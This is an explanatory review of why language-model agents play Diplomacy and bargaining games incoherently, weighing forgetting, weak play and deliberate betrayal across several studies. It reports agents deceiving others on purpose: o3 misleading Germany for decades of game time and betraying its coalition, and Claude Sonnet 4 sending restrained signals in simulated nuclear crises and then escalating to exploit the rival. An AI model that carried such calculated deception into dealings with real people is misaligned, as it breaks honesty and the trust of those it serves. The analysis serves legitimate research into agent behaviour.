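# Strategic incoherence of language-model agents in Diplomacy and bargaining

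## How language models play Diplomacy and bargain, and what counts as incoherence

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game set in Europe just before the First World War. It has no dice, and players negotiate freely, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, can play the game as agents. Software gives them the state of the board and carries out the moves they write. Researchers also have such agents bargain, for instance over the price of a good. Strategic coherence is the degree to which an agent's messages, plans and moves over many turns serve one stable goal.

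Language-model agents often drop agreements, take gains that lead to larger losses later, believe rivals too readily and abandon their own plans. This behavior has three competing explanations. The agents may hold no goal across turns. They may pursue victory and break their word on purpose, which Diplomacy permits. Or they may have that goal but play badly because their memory, their knowledge of the game or the software around them fails. A single bad move usually fits all three, so choosing between them depends heavily on what the agents see when they move and on which observations count as a failure.

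### The rules of Diplomacy

Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) gives each player one "power": Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four of the map's provinces are supply centres, each of which sustains one army or fleet. Every power starts with three centres except Russia, which has four, and the other twelve start empty. A power that holds 18 centres after an autumn turn wins. The players can also agree to end the game earlier, and all who still have units then share the draw equally.

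Each game year has a spring and an autumn turn. The players talk, then write an order for each of their units. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army. All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. A support order adds one unit's strength to another unit's move or defence, so a supported attacker can push out an unsupported defender. The supported unit may belong to another player, so support is the main help allies can offer each other.

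A unit can give support only in a province it could move into itself, and the support order must match the move that the other player actually orders. If an army in Bohemia supports a move from Munich to Silesia and the Munich army goes to Tyrolia instead, the support fails. An attack on the supporting unit from a third province also cuts the support.

Players are not bound by anything they tell each other. Only self-interest gives a player reason to keep a commitment, meaning a statement to another player about one's own future action. In one of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia and then orders the army to stay, so neither the German army that was to move in nor the fleet behind it can advance. Wizards of the Coast adds that a player needs help to survive but must eventually stand alone to win. Breaking an alliance is therefore not in itself a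 sign of bad play, but Renegade Game Studios warns in its *Quick Start Rules* (2023) that players who lie all the time end up without willing allies.

In Diplomacy, a legal order stands even if the player wrote it by mistake, and an illegal order becomes a hold. The public record of a game therefore shows what each unit did but not why, which matters when interpreting language models' failures.

Players call the game with messages "full-press" and the game without them "no-press".

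### One turn of a language-model player

A language model takes in text and returns text, and it keeps nothing between calls unless the new text includes it. To play Diplomacy, it needs a harness, a program that turns the game into text, stores the model's notes for later calls and converts its replies into moves. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness that lets ordinary models play full-press games without extra training, and they printed its prompts. Earlier Diplomacy programs, such as Meta's Cicero (2022), had needed long training on human games and specialised components. The paper by Duffy and colleagues appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial-intelligence conference.

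At the start of each turn, the harness gives the model a text description of the board. It lists all units, the owner of each supply centre, and the orders of earlier turns with their results. It also adds local detail for each territory. For a Russian fleet in Sevastopol, this includes the three neighbouring provinces, the nearest Turkish units with the path to each, and the nearest centres that Russia does not own. Every's *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* (2025) describes the failed first version that led to this format. That version gave the models tables of every territory, unit and possible move. Games froze, and the models played seemingly random moves, many of them against the rules. The team then realised that a person could not play from that text.

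Along with the board, the model gets a list of legal orders, which is meant to reduce unusable replies. The list covers a power's own moves and supports for its own units, but it omits supports for other powers' units, the one kind of order that keeps a promise to help an ally. The order prompt includes a note about this omission, and the model has to work out such orders from the positions.

The harness also gives the model a small amount of memory. The model rates every other power as Enemy, Unfriendly, Neutral, Friendly or Ally, scored from −2 to 2, and updates the ratings after a round of negotiation. It keeps a list of current goals and a private diary. The harness includes all three in later prompts. The system prompt sets the ultimate goal of 18 supply centres and advises the model to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds.

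All seven models then write messages at the same time, each addressed to everyone or to a single power. Each model is instructed to prioritize replies to recent messages and keep its threads consistent, unless it chooses to ignore someone. Under the rules in Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a model in the public games of June 2025 could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. In Softmax's *Cogplomacy*, a separate environment, each power writes one public broadcast and up to six private letters.

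After a round of messages, the model in the Duffy harness writes a summary for itself. It records the agreements, updates its goals and relationships, and states its intentions for the coming orders, "including moves you have agreed to" and whether it plans to carry them out. The prompt includes a warning that the full negotiation log will not be available when the model writes orders, so anything important has to go into the summary. But the printed template for writing orders has a field for the current round's messages. It is unclear from the prompts alone how much of the conversation the model receives when it writes orders, and any claim that a model "forgot" a promise has to account for this.

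In the last step, the model reasons in writing and then lists its orders in a fixed format. If it takes longer than 30 seconds or returns malformed or illegal orders, the harness tries again. If the retry also fails, the unit holds. A game engine resolves all the orders, and the next turn begins.

### The benchmark setting

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues always have the tested model play France, while six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model from Mistral with 24 billion parameters, play the other powers. Each tested model plays 20 full-press games with three rounds of negotiation per phase. Games stop at the end of 1925 if nobody has won, so a full game has 50 movement turns, two for each year from 1901. They used their plainer prompts rather than the ones they had tuned for stronger play, to see how the models behave by default.

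The score is the last year in which France is alive, plus its supply centres at that point, plus a bonus for an early win:

Score = Y_alive + SC + (Y_max − Y_win, if France wins)

The reported averages run from about 29 to 41, which suggests that the researchers count years from 1900. On that count, France scores 37 if it survives to 1925 with 12 centres, and 25 + 18 + 10 = 53 if it wins in 1915 with 18 centres.

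The benchmark's scoring rewards a different goal from the one in the prompt. The order prompt reads "Control 18 supply centers. Nothing else will do", yet half the benchmark's points can come from staying alive. A model that risks everything for a win and collapses in 1912 will score far worse than one that holds eight centres for two decades, though it may have served its stated goal better. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether a model is coherent. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is also narrow, since the model plays only one power, against weak and identical opponents, with few rounds of negotiation. Trusting or cheating a stronger opponent than Devstral-Small might leave France worse off.

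### Bargaining

A bargaining game has the same elements on a smaller scale, and its arithmetic makes some failures easier to see. Suppose a seller would accept 60 or more and a buyer would pay at most 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices each would accept rather than go without a deal. The surplus, or total gain from a deal, is 100 − 60 = 40, and the price only determines how they divide it. At 75, the seller gains 15 and the buyer 25. Neither side normally knows the other's reservation price, so each has a reason to misstate its own.

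In the usual alternating-offers format, one side proposes a price and the other accepts or makes a counter-offer. Each round of delay shrinks the value of a deal to a fraction δ of what it was, because otherwise the two sides could bargain forever. With δ = 0.9, the surplus of 40 is worth 36 after one refusal and 32.4 after two.

If both sides know all the numbers and can bargain for any number of rounds, this is enough to work out a division. The proposer gets a share x of the surplus, so a responder who refuses and becomes the proposer one round later gets a share worth δx today. A proposer who looks ahead offers exactly δx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx and therefore x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 per cent, or 21 of the 40, and the responder gets 19. A seller who makes the first offer should ask for about 81.

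Real bargainers know less than the formula assumes, so it can't be used to test them, but it illustrates what looking ahead means here. A buyer who accepts a price of 95 because a gain of 5 is better than nothing has ignored the next round, as has one who repeatedly rejects 81 in the hope of 79 while the surplus shrinks.

### Four failures and how to observe them

The four kinds of incoherence below each involve a mismatch between things an observer can compare: messages, private notes, orders and the information available at the time. Losing and lying do not count as incoherence, because a sound plan can fail when three neighbours happen to attack at once, and an agent can lie coherently throughout a game.

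A forgotten commitment is a promise that the agent stops considering without having decided to break it. The evidence is a message promising a specific act, such as a particular army supporting a particular move, followed by a different order, with no mention of the promise or a reason to break it in the notes and reasoning in between. This omission only suggests forgetting, since a model need not write down everything that influences it. A better test is to replay the decision with the promise restored to the notes and count how often the model now keeps it. Critical State Analysis, a method developed by Duffy and colleagues, would also work here. It replays a single phase between 30 and 120 times under altered conditions, with roughly one-eightieth of the text processing that full games would need. They used it to compare prompts and styles of persuasion.

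A move is myopic if it gains the agent something now but loses it more later, judged by the agent's own stated goal. If France takes a centre from its only ally in autumn 1902 and has lost two of its own by 1904 because that ally retaliated, the result suggests myopia but doesn't prove it, since orders are simultaneous and a good gamble can fail. The fair test is to play both the capture and the alternative forward many times from the same position and compare the average results several turns later. The prompt also matters, because a model urged to expand aggressively may take the centre to follow its instructions.

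Naive trust means acting on another player's word when that player's incentives or record give good reason to doubt it. To identify it, an observer looks for an action that succeeds only if the other player keeps its promise, such as leaving a border undefended, and then checks whether the agent could see warning signs, such as earlier broken promises or enemy units placed to exploit a lie. Replays without the reassuring message would show whether the message changed the agent's action. An agent can be deceived without being naive. In the rulebook's Prussian example, Germany loses one turn by believing Russia, but with no history of lies, that may have been a fair risk.

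An agent's plan is inconsistent when its private aims conflict with each other or with its orders, whatever it has told other players. For example, France might name Munich as its target in its summary, then order the only army within reach of Munich to pull back. An agent's goals might also reverse from one season to the next. These conflicts count as failures only if no new message or change on the board explains them, because an agent that never revises its plans also plays badly.

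All four also apply to bargaining. A buyer may call 80 its final offer, then bid 85 with no sign of noticing the change. It may accept a poor first offer when a counter-offer would have risked little. It may believe in a rival bidder for whom the seller has given no evidence. Or it may set a ceiling of 100 in its private notes and then agree to pay 110. The last case is the easiest to check because the observer needs only two numbers. The check must use the ceiling in the private notes, since one stated publicly may be a bluff.

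### The army in Picardy

Suppose a German army holds Belgium without support. France promises England that its army in Picardy will support England's fleet from the English Channel into Belgium (A Pic S F Eng–Bel). When the orders are revealed, France has instead ordered the army to Burgundy (A Pic–Bur). England's fleet attacks alone, and because its strength only equals the defender's, it stays in the English Channel.

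The message does not match the order. Four different explanations fit, and the first two in the table are lapses, meaning that the agent broke a commitment it did not plan to break.

| Explanation | What the private record would contain |
|---|---|
| Forgotten promise | No trace of the promise in the summary or in the reasoning before the order; when the promise is back in the text, replays mostly produce the support order |
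| Faulty order | A continued intention to help England, followed by a rejected support order or a mistaken belief about the map or the rules |
| Sensible change of plan | News that arrived after the promise, and reasoning that weighs it against the promise |
| Planned betrayal | A private note from before the promise that already sends the army to Burgundy |

The model may have made the faulty order, moving its army from Picardy to Burgundy, because it confused "support" with "move close to" and Burgundy borders Belgium. Or it may have written a support order in the wrong format, had it rejected, and then picked from the list of legal orders, which does not include support for an English fleet. If the model had written a bad order and never corrected it, the army would have held in Picardy, so some reply must have contained the move to Burgundy. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator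 would want to see every rejected attempt as well as the final order.

France might sensibly change its plan if, in the last round of messages, Italy reveals that Germany is about to send its Munich army into Burgundy, next to Paris and Marseilles. France then moves its own army into Burgundy to block the German one. England still loses France's support, and may be right to complain if France had time to send a warning, but France has kept to its goal.

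A betrayal counts as planned only if the intention came before the promise. In the Duffy harness, the model writes its summary after a round of messages, so a summary that reads "we will not support England" may record an intention formed after the promise was made. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, avoid this problem in a set of simpler repeated games. Their agents write a private plan, then make a public announcement, then choose an action. If the plan departs from the announcement and the action follows the plan, the researchers call the deception premeditated. If the plan and announcement agree and only the action departs, they call it an impulsive deviation. In the Picardy case, that second label would cover forgetting, a botched order and a sensible change of mind, so the three-stage record is much better at identifying planned betrayal than at distinguishing other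 reasons for breaking a promise.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) scores the reasoning that nine models produce in one-shot games for awareness of deception. Duffy and colleagues instead count broken promises, using a language-model judge that receives the promises and the subsequent orders but not the diary. The judge's prompt offers labels such as "opportunistic" and "strategic" for the motive. The judge can tell that France did not support England, but it has to guess the motive. This affects how to read the mean rates of 35 to 51 per cent broken promises that Duffy and colleagues report for four models.

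Even a complete private record may not show why a model acted. Shi and colleagues point out that the model also generates the written plan, which may not reflect the process that led to the action, so they use the term "self-reported premeditation". A diary entry describing a betrayal in advance is good evidence that the written plan and the move agree. To show that the plan caused the move, researchers would have to alter the diary, replay the turn many times and check whether the model still makes the same move.

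## The view that agents do not hold a goal over many turns

One explanation for incoherent play is that the agents have no goal that lasts from one turn to the next. A model told to win 18 supply centres will write about winning them, but on this view its orders depend mostly on the rest of the prompt, such as a rival's latest message. The agent could still act sensibly within each turn, pursuing Munich in spring and something unrelated in autumn.

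As an argument, it has four premises:

1. An agent that holds a goal over many turns makes moves that pay off only later, and it follows them up unless new information makes that a bad idea.
2. Language-model agents readily state plans of this kind.
3. They often fail to carry out these plans, although no new information explains the change.
4. They had the skill and the information to carry them out.

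On this view, therefore, the agents' stated goals do not determine how they play. For example, suppose France moves an army to Burgundy, which has no supply centre, and says it plans to attack Munich from there with support from a second army. The move gains nothing until the attack. If the army returns to Paris the next turn, although Paris is not threatened and no other player has sent a message, France has wasted two turns and its stated plan had no effect on what it did.

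The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Without it, the same reasoning would imply that a chess beginner who loses a queen has no goal, even though the beginner still wants to win. Evidence for the view therefore has to come from failures that the agent could have avoided.

### Offers that contradict private notes

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether agents act on their own stated aims. They had two language models negotiate, for instance as landlord and tenant, over one or two issues such as the monthly rent. Each agent had a private table of how many points each outcome was worth to it, and its goal was to earn as many points as possible. If they left any issue unsettled, both got zero.

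On each turn, an agent wrote a private note and then a public message. It could see all the public messages, but only its most recent notes. The game ended when both sides used a fixed phrase of agreement, or after ten rounds.

The agent had to state in its note which offers it would accept. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a pizza, and Alice writes in her note that she needs at least five slices. If she then proposes in her message to take four, Davidson and colleagues count this as a failure of "internal faithfulness". Alice also has to estimate what Bob would accept. If she thinks he would settle for three slices but offers him four, they count this as a failure of "external faithfulness", because by her own estimate she has given away a slice.

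They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's chat-bison, Anthropic's Claude 2, two of Cohere's Command models, and Meta's Llama 2 models. The Llama 2 models failed the qualifying round, which required one agreement in ten games. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the results mainly show the problem as it was in 2023. The averages below are from games in which each model played against a copy of itself.

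| Model | Internal faithfulness | External faithfulness | Private positions matched | Both also declared agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91% | 92% | 28% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 91% | 85% | 46% | 40% |
| Command | 85% | 76% | 36% | 18% |
| Command-light | 84% | 78% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude 2 | 79% | 77% | 61% | 26% |
| chat-bison | 79% | 61% | 19% | 10% |

Claude 2 and chat-bison contradicted their own stated limits about a fifth of the time. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because the agent writes the note immediately before the message, and it takes little skill to avoid offering less than a number one has just written down. These are real mismatches between a stated aim and an action, but each spans only one step, so the measure can't show whether an agent holds a goal over many turns. An agent could lower its limit from six slices to two over ten rounds and still get a perfect score,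 provided each offer matched its latest note. Lowering the limit might even be sensible, since failing to reach a deal is worth zero.

The agreement rates are even weaker evidence for the view. GPT-4 had the best faithfulness scores but one of the lowest rates of agreement, and it used 9.6 of the ten rounds on average. EPFL, the Swiss university where most of the researchers worked, noted in a summary (2024) that tough negotiators may push too far and end up with nothing. An agent that does this has bargained badly, but it may have held its goal throughout. In more than half of the Claude 2 games where the two private positions matched, the agents never both used the phrase that would have closed the deal. Claude 2 also kept to the word limit in fewer than a tenth of its notes and messages, so it seems to have had trouble with the procedure generally.

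Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, cite Davidson and colleagues as finding that models fail to maintain consistent goals. This claim goes beyond what the faithfulness scores measure, although Bergemann and colleagues also report that newer models accept deals at a loss.

### Longer plans

If agents lose their goals over time, they should do worse as plans get longer. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planning puzzles, board games, a cooperative card game and Diplomacy. In each of the 1,280 planning puzzles, the model reads a starting position, a goal and the permitted actions, then writes a full sequence of steps. In one puzzle, it must restack blocks in a given order.

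OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers), solved 59 per cent of the puzzles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 9 per cent, mostly puzzles that needed only short plans. The puzzles it solved required about 7 steps on average, compared with about 27 for o1. These averages come from dividing a score that Yao and colleagues report, which gives more credit for longer puzzles, by each model's success rate.

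This result fits the view, but a steady rate of small errors would also produce it. An agent that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time will complete 87 per cent of 7-step plans and only 58 per cent of 27-step plans, even if it never forgets the goal. Another of the tests supports this explanation. The model gets a starting square and a list of moves up, down, left and right, and has to work out the final square. The task requires it to track a position but not to hold a goal, and GPT-4o still got worse as the list grew. o1 made no mistakes on lists of up to 29 moves.

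The types of error in the planning puzzles are more informative. GPT-4o broke a rule in 82 per cent of the puzzles and wrote a legal plan that missed the goal in fewer than 4 per cent, so its failures were mostly weak play. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke a rule in only 29 per cent but wrote a legal plan that missed the goal in 45 per cent, which is closer to what the view predicts. But a plan that leaves one block out of place counts the same as one that ignores the goal. The model also writes the whole plan in one reply, so there are no intervening turns that could displace the goal.

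### More players

For Diplomacy, Yao and colleagues divided the seven powers among two to five agents and recorded how many supply centres the tested agent held at the end. They played each setting without and with negotiation, and each pair of numbers in the table gives the results in that order.

| Agents | Powers of the tested agent | Centres at the start | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
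| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 10 | 27 / 15 | 22 / 18 | 16 / 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 7 | 20 / 10 | 15 / 18 | 6 / 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 4 | 17 / 10 | 15 / 17 | 7 / 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 3 | 15 / 4 | 1 / 6 | 0 / 1 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that models "lose traction" as the number of agents grows, but the tested agent also starts with fewer centres each time agents are added. Without negotiation, o1 gained 17 centres in the two-agent game and 13, 13 and 12 in the games with more agents, so most of its apparent decline comes from the smaller start. Its map position and opponents also changed, and each result seems to come from a single game.

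Adding players does not reliably make a model less coherent. In the card game Hanabi, o1's average score fell only from 16.4 to 14.2 out of 25 as the number of players rose from two to five, while that of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, rose from 6 to 13. Unequal starts do not affect these results, because all the players are copies of the same model and share one score.

Negotiation had a clearer effect on o1, which ended with far fewer centres in all four settings when the agents could talk. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts o1's planning. If they are right, the result would be good evidence for the view, since the goal in the prompt stayed the same and only the conversation was new.

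In the four-agent game, negotiation raised the success rate of o1's moves from 70 to 85 per cent and that of its attacks from 44 to 83 per cent. But o1 attempted only 12 attacks with negotiation, compared with 64 without it. In a separate set of games between six models, o1 sent about nine messages promoting peace for each one provoking conflict. The prompt for writing orders gives "absolute domination" as the goal, so friendly conversation may have drawn o1 away from it. Its neighbours may also have used the negotiations to gang up on it, leaving it with fewer units and so fewer chances to attack. Comparing attacks per unit from similar positions would help to separate these explanations.

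The six-model games also support the second premise. In each round, the model wrote a negotiation strategy along with its messages, and a language-model judge checked whether the two agreed. The judge found agreement in at least 98 per cent of cases for every model, and human checks of a sample almost always confirmed its decisions. However, the model wrote both in the same reply, and the judge did not compare the strategy with the orders that followed. A high score therefore shows that agents can describe a plan consistently, but not whether they carry it out.

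### France against powers that never move

In the cleanest of the Diplomacy tests, one model plays France while the other six powers stay where they are, build nothing and send no messages. The model has nobody to betray or trust, so any failure must come from its goal or its ability.

o1-preview won this game in 7 years, a human player in 8, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16. No other model won within the 20-year limit. DeepSeek-R1 ended with 16 centres, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 9, o1-mini with 8 and GPT-4o-mini with 6.

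France can get from its three starting centres to 15 without defeating any units if it finds routes to the twelve that start empty. To win, it has to take at least three more from other powers, using supported attacks wherever a unit is defending. A model that stops at 15 or 16 may simply be bad at supported attacks. In separate knowledge checks, nearly all the models did well at listing units and neighbouring territories, but much worse at working out which territories they could attack and how much support each attack would need.

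This excuse is weaker for o1-mini. With only 8 centres, it must have left at least seven others untaken for 20 years, although no other power owned them or was trying to take them. A unit needs no support to enter an empty centre, only a route and enough turns to get there. This result fits the loss of a goal better than any other in *SPIN-Bench*. The reasoning that o1-mini wrote each turn would help to settle whether it lost the goal. It probably did if it stopped mentioning the empty centres, but if it kept naming them as targets and sending units the wrong way, the problem was ability.

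Yao and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on this board with parts of its prompt removed. The full prompt included a step-by-step guide to choosing orders and a form in which the model had to list facts, such as its own units, the territories next to them and the number of units each attack would need. With the full prompt, GPT-4o won in 16 years, holding 19 centres. Without the guide, it had 17 centres after 20 years, and without the guide or the form it had 15.

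The lower totals point to weak play. The model still expanded from 3 centres to 15 with no help, and writing out facts about the board seems to have improved its results. However, the guide also contained a reminder to take as many supply centres as possible. Removing the guide took away both advice and a restatement of the goal, so some of the drop from 19 to 17 could have come from a weaker hold on the goal. The form did not restate the goal, and removing it lowered the total by another two centres. These differences are small, and each version appears to have played only once.

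Yao and colleagues say that relying on fixed prompt templates is a main limitation of their work, and that the benchmark cannot cover the full range of real strategic and social interactions. Newer models have also replaced the ones they tested.

### Waiting for a second marshmallow

A much simpler task can test the fourth premise, because a lack of skill is unlikely to explain failure at it. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, adapted an experiment from the 1970s in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. At each of up to 20 steps, the agent says either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one marshmallow and ends the run, and waiting to the end earns two.

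The study covered 84,540 such runs of eight models under 64 combinations of conditions. Some agents could see what others had done. The prompts gave some agents a persona, such as a child, a senior, or someone who craves marshmallows. They also required some agents to question themselves before deciding and made this optional for others.

A success rate at the end would not show when agents fail, so Bogdanov and colleagues treat eating as an event that happens at a certain time, as medical researchers do with deaths in a clinical trial. The hazard h(t) is the chance that an agent eats at step t, given that it has waited until then. An agent that waits to the end never has the event, and it counts as having survived all 20 steps. They then estimate how each condition changes the hazard:

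ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here α(t) describes how the risk varies from step to step. Each x marks whether a condition or model applies, and raising e to the power of its β gives the odds ratio, the number by which that condition or model multiplies the odds of eating.

Small changes in an agent's chance of eating at each step have a large effect over 20 steps. If the chance is 1 per cent, the agent will reach the end about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). An odds ratio of 8.65 raises that chance to about 8 per cent, and the agent will then reach the end only about 19 per cent of the time.

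Bogdanov and colleagues found an odds ratio of 8.65 for a child persona compared with an adult one, and 5.60 for a senior. Agents that craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of those with no stated taste. Seeing other agents' choices made no detectable difference, and requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by about 10 per cent.

About one run in six ended with the agent eating early, often at the very start. The models varied widely, with GPT-4o-mini accounting for only 15 of the 13,780 explanations the researchers could classify and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for 4,545.

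The agents wrote these explanations just before eating. The researchers developed seven categories by hand from 100 examples, then had a language model sort the rest and checked a sample of its work. Impulse or craving accounted for 37 per cent of the explanations, weighing of costs and benefits for 34 per cent, appeals to what the agent should or may do for 13 per cent, and tiredness or boredom for 11 per cent. Less than 2 per cent expressed confusion about the rules.

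The explanations also changed over time. The share of failures attributed to impulse fell from 43 per cent early on to 16 per cent later, while the share attributed to tiredness rose to 20 per cent. Bogdanov and colleagues do not treat the explanations as evidence of what caused the choice. They think the models are most likely reproducing the way people write about self-control.

Late failures are the best evidence in this experiment that a goal can fade. An agent that wants two marshmallows has more reason to wait at every step, because the reward stays the same while the remaining wait gets shorter. Yet in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small, the hazard of eating rose again between minutes 14 and 19. In one printed example, GPT-4o-mini ate at minute 17. The growing record of earlier turns may have contributed to such failures, which would make them partly a memory problem.

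The effect of the personas suggests that in most of the other failures, the agent may have been acting in character rather than losing its goal. The printed rules describe the two options but do not tell the agent to earn as many marshmallows as it can, so an agent playing a child who craves marshmallows may eat one because it is following that role. Bogdanov and colleagues accept that personas may themselves work as objectives. When they removed the personas, the risk of eating became flatter across all 20 steps, and nearly every agent waited to the end.

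The task offers only two actions, and the models are mostly small or old. Bogdanov and colleagues say that success at it is necessary but not sufficient for real-world reliability. Still, the runs without personas are evidence against the broadest form of the view, since even these models could keep to a simple goal for 20 steps. The results leave room for a narrower view, that agents hold a goal until something else in the prompt conflicts with it. In full-press Diplomacy, that could be a message from a rival, since rivals write much of the prompt.

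## The view that agents pursue winning and break promises on purpose

A player who wants to win at Diplomacy has good reason to hide its plans, so its play can look erratic to anyone who sees only its messages and moves. On this view, many apparent failures are deliberate. The agent tries to win throughout, keeping its promises while they help and breaking them when that helps more. When it seems to forget an agreement or suddenly change course, it is following a plan that it did not share with the other players.

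Some arithmetic shows how one constant aim can produce both loyalty and betrayal. Suppose an alliance with England is worth one supply centre a year to France, and a surprise attack would win four centres at once but end the alliance. With eight years left, France would give up eight centres to gain four, so it should keep its word. With three years left, it should attack. In general, if the attack gains g centres, the alliance yields v a year and T years remain, France should attack when

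g > v × T

This leaves out, among other things, the chance that England attacks first and the damage to France's reputation with the other powers. But if France followed this rule for a whole game, it would be a faithful ally for years and then turn on England without warning.

If this view is right, an agent's private notes should contain planned betrayals like the one in the Picardy example. The earlier a plan appears, the longer the agent must have held its aim. Betrayals should also depend on the stakes and the time left, since an agent that merely loses track of its promises would break them regardless of their value.

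### Every's public games

In June 2025, the media company Every streamed public games of Diplomacy with players drawn from a pool of 18 models. *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?*, Every's newsletter about the project, describes dozens of games lasting up to 36 hours each. The standout player was OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1. In one game, o3 played Italy and told Germany, played by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they were allies while it worked to defeat Germany. Every reports that o3 kept this up for more than 40 game years, or over 80 movement turns.

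o3 also won by forming a coalition and then betraying it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win as Germany, o3 led the other powers in a "stop Germany coalition". It secretly protected Germany from elimination at the same time, and at the last moment it changed course and took the victory for itself. An observer without access to its private notes might have called this inconsistent, since o3 was fighting Germany and saving it in the same period. But a weakened Germany that stayed in the game could have kept o3's partners busy, so both actions could serve a plan to win.

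The private diaries in Every's harness give some evidence of intent. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, a news report that draws on Duffy's account of the games, describes an entry in which o3 noted that it had deliberately misled Germany and was prepared to "exploit German collapse". That makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. The entry links at least two moves, a past lie and a future attack, but it does not show when o3 formed the plan. o3 could have decided to betray Germany years earlier, or only once Germany began to weaken.

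Anthropic's Claude models are harder to fit into this view. Every reported that they preferred peace even when it meant certain defeat, and in its launch note singled out Claude Opus 4 for refusing to betray anyone while it was losing. Firstpost describes a game in which Claude was allied with Gemini 2.5 Pro until o3 persuaded it to change sides by offering a four-way draw. o3 then eliminated Claude and won. Every's published rules for these games do not mention draws, so a draw may never have been possible.

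An agent that refuses every betrayal in this game gives up some of its best chances to win. It may still be coherent if it values peace or honesty above winning throughout the game. Claude's diaries would help to settle whether it did. If Claude repeatedly wrote that it accepted losing in order to keep its word, it had a stable goal of its own. It was incoherent if it kept planning for 18 centres but gave orders that did nothing to get them.

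Some of the behavior may also have been role-play. DeepSeek's R1 opened one game with the threat "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight", and its personality changed with the country it played, much as personas changed what agents did in the marshmallow task. o3 may have been playing the schemer people expect in Diplomacy. But if it played that part steadily for 40 game years and won, it matters little for its coherence whether it was playing a role or pursuing a goal.

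All of these are selected episodes, not a controlled test. Firstpost reports 15 runs, with o3 the clear overall winner, while Every mentions dozens of games. A fair assessment would need to include the alliances that o3 broke without any earlier note and the betrayals it planned but never carried out. A game of 80 turns can also contain 2,800 messages, at the limit of five per player each turn. With hindsight, someone working backwards from the victory could easily join several short, opportunistic lies into one long deception. The episodes are therefore better evidence of planning over a few turns than over a whole game. A controlled test, like the three-stage record that Shi and colleagues use, would put each intention in writing before anyone knew the outcome.

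### Public signals and private actions in nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival states in simulated nuclear crises, and recorded what they said separately from what they did. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

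On every turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its rival's next move. It then publicly signals what it intends to do and chooses an action, which may differ from the signal. The 30 actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each has a value between −95 and 1,000 that the models do not see. Both sides act at the same time, and the one with the higher-valued action gains territory in proportion to the gap. The game ends when one side leads by 5 points.

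Payne counts a signal as matching the action if the two are within 50 points of each other. The win–loss records below leave out games between copies.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
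| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

Forgetting is unlikely to explain the gaps, because a model chooses its signal and its action in the same phase of the turn. Claude's gaps also grew with the stakes, as expected if they were deliberate. Its action matched its signal in 84 per cent of turns when the action was worth less than 200 points. Between 200 and 500 points, the action matched in only 27 per cent of turns and went beyond the signal in 70 per cent. Payne concludes that Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. In his summary of the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he quotes Claude's private reason for one such move. Claude wrote that its rival probably expected more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

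The scoring may account for part of this pattern. The lowest options lie close together, so a model that announces the recall of its cultural attachés (3 points) and then orders incursions across the border (50 points) still gets a match. Between 175 and 950 points, neighbouring options are 75 to 150 points apart, so a one-step difference breaks the match. Accidents may add to the mismatches. For nuclear-level actions, the simulation has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing the model's choice with one up to three steps higher. Payne's printed record of one game lists such an action at its raised value. If he also used raised values to calculate his match rates, he counted some accidents as deception.

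It is also unclear whether the rival sees a signal in time to be deceived by it. According to one appendix, the rival sees it only on the following turn, when the action is already known, but another passage describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn. If the appendix is right, a false signal can affect a model's reputation but can't mislead the rival about the move itself, so it is not much like a broken promise in Diplomacy.

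Claude's quoted reasoning shows that it took advantage of its earlier restraint, but not that it had held back for that purpose. Showing that would require a note from the quiet opening turns in which Claude planned to escalate later. The quotation is evidence only of planning within a turn, or perhaps over a few turns.

### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

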